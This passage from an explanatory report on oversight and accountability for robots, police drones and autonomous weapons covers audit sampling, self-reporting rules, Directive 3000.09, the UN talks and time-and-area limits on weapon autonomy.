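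Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report on Cruise blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

| Date | Who acted | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
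| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and a period of closer reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

That admission doesn't fit well with the law firm's milder view of the company's intentions. The review was still useful, since the firm published harsh findings about the client paying it. But a company shouldn't expect a review it commissioned to settle questions about its own honesty.

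The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits did much more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The engineering problem was easier to solve, and within about five weeks Cruise had recalled 950 cars for a software change meant to keep them stationary after a similar collision.

The power company can avoid the same failure by requiring its first written notice to open with the worst fact anyone at the company knows. After the accident at pole 44, the notice would open with "our robot reversed over a man's foot" rather than "a robot carrying out a safety manoeuvre came into contact with a worker". The investigator reads the notice before the general counsel signs it, and can insist on adding anything the regulator would be angry to discover later. If the company learns something new, it corrects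 the notice within a day.

### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

Suppose a supervisor approves a detour after looking at the wrong robot's picture. She realises at once and stops the robot, and nobody else notices. If she reports the mistake, the company can change the screen before a colleague makes the same mistake when a worker is on the track. But she will probably keep quiet if she expects a formal warning, and the threat of one wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because she didn't make it on purpose.

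The objection is that protection weakens accountability. A careless supervisor could escape the consequences by filling in a form, and her more careful colleagues would see her do it. Someone she injured might also reasonably want more than for the industry to learn from an anonymous account.

Protecting people who report their own honest mistakes is a better policy than punishing them, provided that the protection has limits. Cranefield and Oren report that many writers see control, including the threat of sanctions, as the main purpose of accountability. But they also describe learning as a purpose, and list four possible remedies for a failure: putting it right, compensating people, punishing those responsible, and making sure it doesn't happen again. Protecting an honest reporter gives up only the punishment, and only for that person. The company still has to provide the other three remedies,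 and without the report it may never learn that they are needed.

Aviation has detailed rules on when people can be punished over safety reports they make. In the US, pilots and others can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use these reports against them. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it will still waive the penalty if the person reported it within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person has no recent violations. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. EU law bars employers from punishing staff over what they report, except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of a risk.

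The American rule would have treated the two problems with the Docklands flight differently. The pilot didn't know about the wind reading, but did know that the show would exceed its permitted height and went ahead. Even if every drone had landed safely, an American pilot could not have used a report to avoid a penalty for the height breach, because it was deliberate. The European test is more lenient, and an excess of six metres among taller buildings might not count as severe.

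These schemes cover aviation. US workplace law forbids an employer to retaliate against someone for reporting an injury or a hazard, but it doesn't protect the reporter from discipline for her own mistake. The power company therefore needs a rule for its ground robots under which anyone who reports her own mistake within 24 hours faces no discipline, unless she meant to cause harm, knowingly took a serious risk, was drunk or lied. A crew leader, a staff representative and someone from outside field operations decide doubtful cases. The reporter's line manager shouldn't take part, because the report may show that he put her on a double shift.

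### Auditing missions on which nothing went wrong

People can report only what they notice, so the company also has to check ordinary work. Software can compare every mission with its authorisation, including the route, speed, hours, wind and software version. An auditor then reviews the differences to judge whether the behaviour or the authorisation is wrong. Suppose robots leave the gravel at pole 31 every morning because a farmer parks his trailer there. Somebody has to talk to the farmer or assess the detour properly, since reminding the supervisors won't help.

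The auditor should also review *overrides*, meaning commands that set aside a limit or a choice the software made. If five supervisors keep overriding the same no-stop zone, the zone is probably drawn badly. A supervisor who makes nearly all the overrides may need training, or she may be covering the most difficult track. The auditor should also check requests that nobody answered, even when the robot parked safely, because they show when the control room had too few people. Answers that arrived within a second or two need review as well, since nobody can study three pictures that fast.

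Actions that were never logged are the hardest to find. A crew might steer a stuck robot past a puddle with a maintenance controller that keeps no record. The mission then looks uneventful, so a review that starts from alerts will miss it. The auditor has to pick quiet missions at random and compare the video with the logged commands. A sideways movement with no matching command is evidence of an unlogged action.

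If 2% of missions hide such an override, the chance that *n* randomly chosen missions all lack one is 0.98^*n*. For *n* = 149 this is 0.049, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The earlier target of 149 staged exceptions without a failure comes from the same calculation.

| Share of missions with a hidden override | Random missions needed for a 95% chance of including one |
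|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The figures are for a large number of missions and an auditor who recognises every override she sees. If there were only 600 missions in the period, 12 of them with hidden overrides, reviewing 132 would be enough. If the auditor misses one in five overrides, she needs to review 186 missions instead of 149.

A clean sample doesn't rule out hidden overrides. If 2% of a month's 1,200 missions had one, that would be 24 missions, and an auditor who reviewed 149 missions would still have a 5% chance of seeing none of them. At 20 minutes each, 149 reviews take about 50 hours, so the company might do a full sample every quarter and a smaller one after any big change. The auditor should draw the sample after the missions are over, so that nobody can act differently on the missions that will be reviewed.

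Random sampling can also miss a problem that affects only a small part of the work. If night missions make up a tenth of the total, about 15 of the 149 sampled will be at night. An auditor worried about tired supervisors should draw a separate sample of night missions.

### Why a low intervention count can be bad news

Managers like to count interventions because the number is easy to collect and seems to measure how well the machines work. If the company pays a bonus for a low count, supervisors can lower it without improving the robots by stepping in late, asking the crew to move the robot by hand, or recording a takeover as "assistance". Managers can also lower it by sending the robots only down easy tracks.

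The invented figures below compare two control rooms over the same number of hours. The auditor reviewed the video to work out when someone should have stepped in.

| | Room A, bonus for few interventions | Room B, no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary interventions made | 10 | 24 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 2 | 6 |
| Interventions in the log | 12 | 30 |
| Necessary interventions missed | 15 | 1 |

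Each room had 25 situations that called for an intervention. Room A missed 15 of its 25, even though it looks more than twice as good in the log.

The same incentive exists when the company grants a robot more autonomy only if its intervention rate is low, even if nobody gets a bonus. The company should keep counting interventions, because a sudden rise may be a sign of a bad update, but it shouldn't tie pay to the count. Staged hazards are a better check on the supervisors. If supervisors in Room A catch 12 of 20 dummies and those in Room B catch 19, the shift leader knows that Room A needs help. Near-miss counts also need careful reading, because they often rise when the company starts protecting people who report. A manager who mistakes this rise for a decline in safety may end the protection just as it begins to work.

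### Who should do the audit

Suppose the power company also inspects cables for a railway, which pays for the service. Four kinds of auditor could then check its work.

| Auditor | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | All records and staff, on any day | May not want to embarrass colleagues or the person who sets her pay |
| The customer, here the railway | What the contract allows, usually only work on its own land | Wants safe work but also a low price |
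| Regulator | Can demand records by law, but has few inspectors | Wants compliance; may be reluctant to find fault with an operation it approved |
| Independent firm | What the company agrees to show it | Wants the company to hire it again |

The internal auditor is best placed to find hidden overrides because she can review raw video and visit the control room unannounced at night. She should report to the board rather than to the head of field operations, whose authorisations she checks. An outside firm can repeat part of her sample once a year. If it finds overrides in missions she passed as clean, the board learns that the robots were overridden more often than her audit showed. The board should choose the firm, give it a fixed term and let it pick its own missions.

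Funding matters for standards as well as audits. Sky Elements provided all of the first-year funding for the Drone Light Show Alliance, which publishes safety standards for drone shows, and says its own control systems meet those standards. The standards may still be good, and the company has also published its fault tests and urged competitors to do the same, which lets outsiders look for weaknesses. But customers shouldn't treat the standards as an independent judgement of the company that paid for them.

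US aviation has an investigator that is separate from the regulator. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the board as an independent agency that investigates every civil aviation accident and issues safety recommendations. The board doesn't approve drone operations, so it can criticise the FAA for approving one, but it can't force anyone to follow its recommendations. No comparable body would normally investigate a robot that injures someone on a farm track.

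The public may also be unable to check a regulator's work, even when the regulator has full access. After three failed flights of its Starship rocket, SpaceX wrote the required mishap reports. The FAA blacked out most of their contents before releasing them, including estimates of where debris had fallen, partly because SpaceX objected, according to ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report on the power company's robots would reveal weak points in the electricity network. The company can still publish how many missions the auditors sampled, what they found and which fixes remain open. People who live along the tracks need that information, and it would be of little use to a saboteur.

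## Police and military operations where force is possible

The power company plans its work so that its robots never hurt anyone. Police and armed forces sometimes use machines to help harm people on purpose, so after an injury, investigators must first establish whether anyone had the right to cause it.

US police may use deadly force only against someone they reasonably believe threatens death or serious injury. Soldiers may attack an enemy who threatens nobody at that moment. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that they must still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A commander is also responsible for subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule is hard to apply to software, which can't commit a crime,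 so lawyers usually treat the machine as a weapon and ask who chose to use it.

An adversary also undermines many civil safeguards. A delivery drone can land by itself when it loses its link, but if a military drone did the same, anyone with a jammer could force it down. Anyone near the power company's robot may stop it, but a police robot can't accept a stop command from the armed man it is approaching. The records may have to stay secret too, because an enemy could use a log of why a weapon selected a target to learn how to avoid selection.

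### Dallas in 2016, San Francisco in 2022

On 7 July 2016, a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the charge. This was probably the first time US police had killed someone with a robot. In 2018, a grand jury declined to indict the officers who carried out the operation.

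The robot had almost no autonomy. An officer steered it and the police chief had approved the plan, so it was clear who made the decision. The department apparently had no rule on whether a machine bought to remove bombs could be used to deliver one. Supporters of the decision argue that storming the building could have cost more lives. Critics reply that using a robot keeps officers out of danger, which removes one of the usual reasons to act immediately. Whether the decision was justified depends largely on whether the gunman could still have hurt anyone else.

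A 2021 California law requires elected bodies to approve police policies on military equipment, so San Francisco residents could argue about a rule on robots and deadly force before police relied on it. On 29 November 2022, the city's legislature voted 8–3 to let police use robots for deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and outweighed the other options, with approval from a senior officer. A week later, after protests, the legislature reversed the decision and sent the question back to a committee.

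### The Policing Project's framework

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, wants lawmakers to decide how police use robots, rather than police departments or individual officers. Its framework for police robots accepts that some uses, such as bomb disposal and search and rescue, have wide support. It deals with weapons and surveillance separately because both are controversial.

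Under the framework, the law would list permitted uses in detail, and police could reuse data only for purposes the law allows. If a drone filmed gardens while looking for a missing walker, officers could not then search the video for cannabis plants unless the law also permitted that.

For each deployment, police would disclose the authorised purpose and how the robot served it, the type of incident, the data and analysis used, and the outcome, including any arrest. They would normally announce in advance where a patrol robot will go and why, because sending robots to one neighbourhood and human officers to another may be discriminatory. A robot outside a mosque or a protest may also keep people away.

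People would decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with the public, while software could steer it around obstacles. The system would log people's commands automatically. Only a person could hold a conversation through the robot, and she would first have to give her name and agency. Outside officials, such as a state attorney general, would carry out routine audits, and the courts or an independent body would remedy violations.

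Under the framework, vendors should also be able to disable a robot if a police department uses it illegally. For national security, by contrast, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The difference is reasonable, because police can usually send officers instead, while soldiers may have no substitute in battle. But a vendor that can disable police robots would have to judge whether its own customer has broken the law, so an outside official should make that decision instead.

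### Drones that answer emergency calls

In a *drone-as-first-responder* programme, police launch a drone from a rooftop when an emergency call comes in, and it often sends back video before any officer arrives. Chula Vista, California, started such a programme in 2018, and many other US departments have copied it.

A drone can prevent the use of force. Chula Vista's police often describe a call about a man reported to be waving a gun. The drone's camera showed that he was holding a cigarette lighter. The department chose that example, but the benefit is plausible because officers who know there is no gun are less likely to shoot.

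Chula Vista publishes a log of its drone flights, with times, routes and reasons. Mehrotra and Marx used it to analyse nearly 10,000 flights for WIRED's *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (2024). They found that roughly one flight in ten had no stated purpose and no matching emergency call, and that poorer neighbourhoods had more drones overhead. More calls may come from those neighbourhoods, which would explain some of the difference, but residents would still be filmed just as much.

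A flight log doesn't show where the camera pointed, who watched or what software analysed the pictures. It also understates how many people a flight affects, because it lists only one flight for one call. A drone that films a strip 100 metres wide over 3 kilometres covers 0.3 square kilometres, which is home to about 900 people in a suburb with 3,000 residents per square kilometre. Departments also count the calls where a drone made sending an officer unnecessary, but a log can't show what the officer would have found.

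### Directive 3000.09 and who approves

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need senior approval twice, but the directive makes several exceptions.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review |
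|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile fired at a chosen tank | A person | No |
| Supervised defence of a base, crewed vehicle or drone against objects such as incoming missiles | The weapon; a person can stop it | No |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming | The weapon | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Before development and again before use |

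The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Similarly, an inspection robot's authorisation has to be reconsidered when it gets a new object detector.

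Reviewers must check that the weapon works in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, that trained people can understand its controls, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from a person, and if jamming has cut the link, it must break off.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines, so it doesn't apply to a surveillance drone, even if the drone's pictures lead to a strike. It also leaves out planning software, but a House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

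In June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, but the Pentagon could have revised it without telling the public. It changed its targeting doctrine that way in April, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open

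The directive's central requirement is that weapons let commanders and the people using them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define the phrase. A person might exercise such judgment by approving each target, by choosing an area and a type of target in advance, or arguably by approving the design. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per person.

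Some flexibility makes sense, because shooting down a missile leaves less time to think than attacking a parked truck. But the military could write down the level of human involvement for each kind of mission. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine, recommends a short statement of where people are involved in each type of operation and what the military gives up by putting them there.

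A Senate panel has approved rules that would make the phrase more specific, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules would set requirements that auditors could at least test: a person would have to be able to supervise a weapon, end its attack and take manual control, and the system would have to keep the data and logic behind its choice of target.

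Good rules also need people to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps staff apply the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage, but the vacancies affect the whole department.

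The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone work under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present, but they give little idea of what the Pentagon will consider appropriate in five years.

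### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate".

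A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group had agreed on possible elements before the conference. The conference's president expects the work to clarify which weapons the law of war already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

Most countries wanted more, and in October 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a mandate. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість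 про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though the main argument for more autonomy has come from its own war.

The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, and campaigners called it watered down. The campaigners are right about the timetable, because two years is a long time when armies are already using the technology. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime, but it doesn't specify how much control a person must keep.

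### Ukraine and the approval of each strike

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that, because of the war in Ukraine, human approval of every strike is no longer a primary safeguard. Approval requires a working communications link, time to decide and a person with attention to spare.

Jamming routinely cuts drones off from their operators in a zone that may reach 25 kilometres on each side of the front. Some drones therefore finish the attack by themselves once a person has locked on to a target, often from hundreds of metres away. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 20 seconds to cover 400 metres, long enough for a passer-by to walk into the blast area.

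The number of targets can also exceed what people can review. Ukraine's Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, which warns that exhausted analysts may approve its suggestions without properly checking them. At five minutes each, 12,000 reviews would take 1,000 hours, which an army could cover with 25 full-time analysts. Peaks are harder to cover because if a tenth of the week's targets appeared in two hours, 50 people would have to work without a pause, and some targets would move before anyone reviewed them.

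The Cipher Brief suggests treating an approval rate near 100% under heavy load as a warning. That is sensible but not enough, because if the software is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will also approve 99% of its targets. Commanders could also add known false targets during exercises and count how many the reviewers reject.

The argument for autonomy is strongest in defence against other machines. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without approval for each one, and people could die if it had to wait for approval during a mass attack. Other examples are weaker than they seem. Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days, but people controlled them remotely throughout. Carey accepts that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable can't be jammed either, so operators can avoid jamming without autonomy, although the cable doesn't help them handle many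 targets at once.

### Limits by area and time

Carey proposes moving the human decision to before launch, when a commander still has time to think.

1. Engineers certify how reliably each weapon can carry out a given task, such as attacking one type of vehicle.
2. The commander divides the battlefield into cells and classifies the risk in each. A cell with a hospital gets a low limit on autonomy, and an empty one a higher limit.
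3. She sets a time at which each permission ends.
4. The weapon carries the map and a clock, so it can change mode at a boundary without a radio link.
5. When the time runs out, the weapon returns to its most restrictive mode.

An investigator can then ask who classified the cell, whether the information was good enough and whether the weapon's rating was justified. Armies already use similar tools, including no-fire areas and *kill boxes*, which are areas where aircraft may attack for a set period.

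A mapped boundary is only as reliable as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Carey says that engineers can measure how far navigation drifts under jamming, and that a weapon with too much drift should not operate autonomously in that cell. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, a drone could be 200 metres out after 10 kilometres, so a hospital 150 metres beyond the boundary would not be safe. People can also set the boundary in the wrong place, as happened with the geofence at the Orlando drone show.

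### Can one decision cover a whole afternoon?

Opponents argue that judgment about a whole area is too general to count as judgment about an attack. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or exactly when and where. The law also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and nobody can know in advance where they will be.

How weak the judgment becomes depends on the size of the cell and how long the permission lasts. Suppose civilians enter each square kilometre of an apparently empty area once every 50 hours on average, independently of one another.

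| Permission | Chance that at least one civilian arrives |
|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre for 30 minutes | 1% |
| 1 square kilometre for 24 hours | 38% |
| 10 square kilometres for 24 hours | 99% |

The first and last commanders used the same procedure, but only the first can reasonably say that she judged the area to be empty.

Carey replies that the practical alternative is often worse. A person who approves machine-generated targets in seconds adds only a signature, but the record makes it look as if she made the choice. He is right, but this is an argument only against hurried approval, and a commander with too few reviewers can attack fewer targets instead. The comparison with kill boxes is also limited, because a pilot in a kill box normally still looks at the target before firing.

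Despite their opposing slogans, both sides support setting some limits in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has recommended limits on how long and over what area autonomous weapons may operate. But it wants those limits to support human judgment about a specific attack, and wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Advance limits seem adequate for interceptors that hit only drones. For weapons that target people, they should supplement human judgment, because the facts that determine whether a person is protected from attack can change within seconds.

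### Verdiesen's framework for before, during and after

Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum (2021) argue in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* that oversight should combine technical controls, the people and procedures around the machine, and outside institutions, before, during and after the machine is used. A stop button or a court provides only part of that oversight.

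Verdiesen, Andrea Aler Tubella and Dignum applied the idea to military surveillance drones in *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (2021). Their method relies on what people can observe before and after a flight, so the reviewer doesn't need to understand the drone's software. It turns a value such as accountability into rules, and the rules into requirements that somebody can check. The table gives an invented example for a drone watching a road near a village.

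| Stage | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Agree on requirements and who will review them | Film only the road; stay out of the village's airspace; return by 15:00 |
| During | Let the drone fly within these limits and record what it does | The drone logs its position and where its camera points |
| After | Compare the record with each requirement and demand an explanation for differences | The camera spent four minutes on a house; the mission commander must say why |

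Reviewing the record after a flight suits a drone that works out of contact, because nobody needs to have watched it live. It gives less protection during the flight, when a breach may do harm that a later explanation can't repair. An enemy may also destroy the drone along with its record. A surveillance drone avoids the hardest case, because filming the wrong house is less serious than bombing it.

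### Who reviews the use of force

| | US police | US armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the record | Internal investigators and prosecutors; lawyers for the injured person if there is a lawsuit | Commanders, military investigators and lawyers; sometimes members of Congress |
| Who can sanction | Police chief, criminal courts, civil juries | Commanders and military courts; foreign victims can rarely sue in the US |
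| What the public learns | Often the flight log and some video, and whatever comes out in court | Usually a summary, while the evidence stays classified |

Police oversight looks stronger than military oversight partly because outsiders can force police to disclose evidence. After Chula Vista refused to release a month of drone video to a newspaper publisher, a California appeals court ruled in 2023 that the footage wasn't automatically exempt from disclosure as investigation records. Police may still withhold individual videos, and determining which ones requires paying a lawyer.

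A US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake only after journalists had reconstructed it from video and interviews. An air force inspector general found that the team had misread what it saw, and that footage showed a child about two minutes before the launch. He found no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. People had watched the targeted car for hours and approved the strike, so human approval did not prevent the error. The public record still contained little about who had decided what.

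In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. The outcome will depend partly on what the targeting systems recorded and who may read it. The Senate panel's proposed record of target selection would help, provided that someone outside the chain of command also receives it. An inspector general with a security clearance could check a random sample of strikes against those records and publish how many breached their limits without revealing how the weapons choose their targets.
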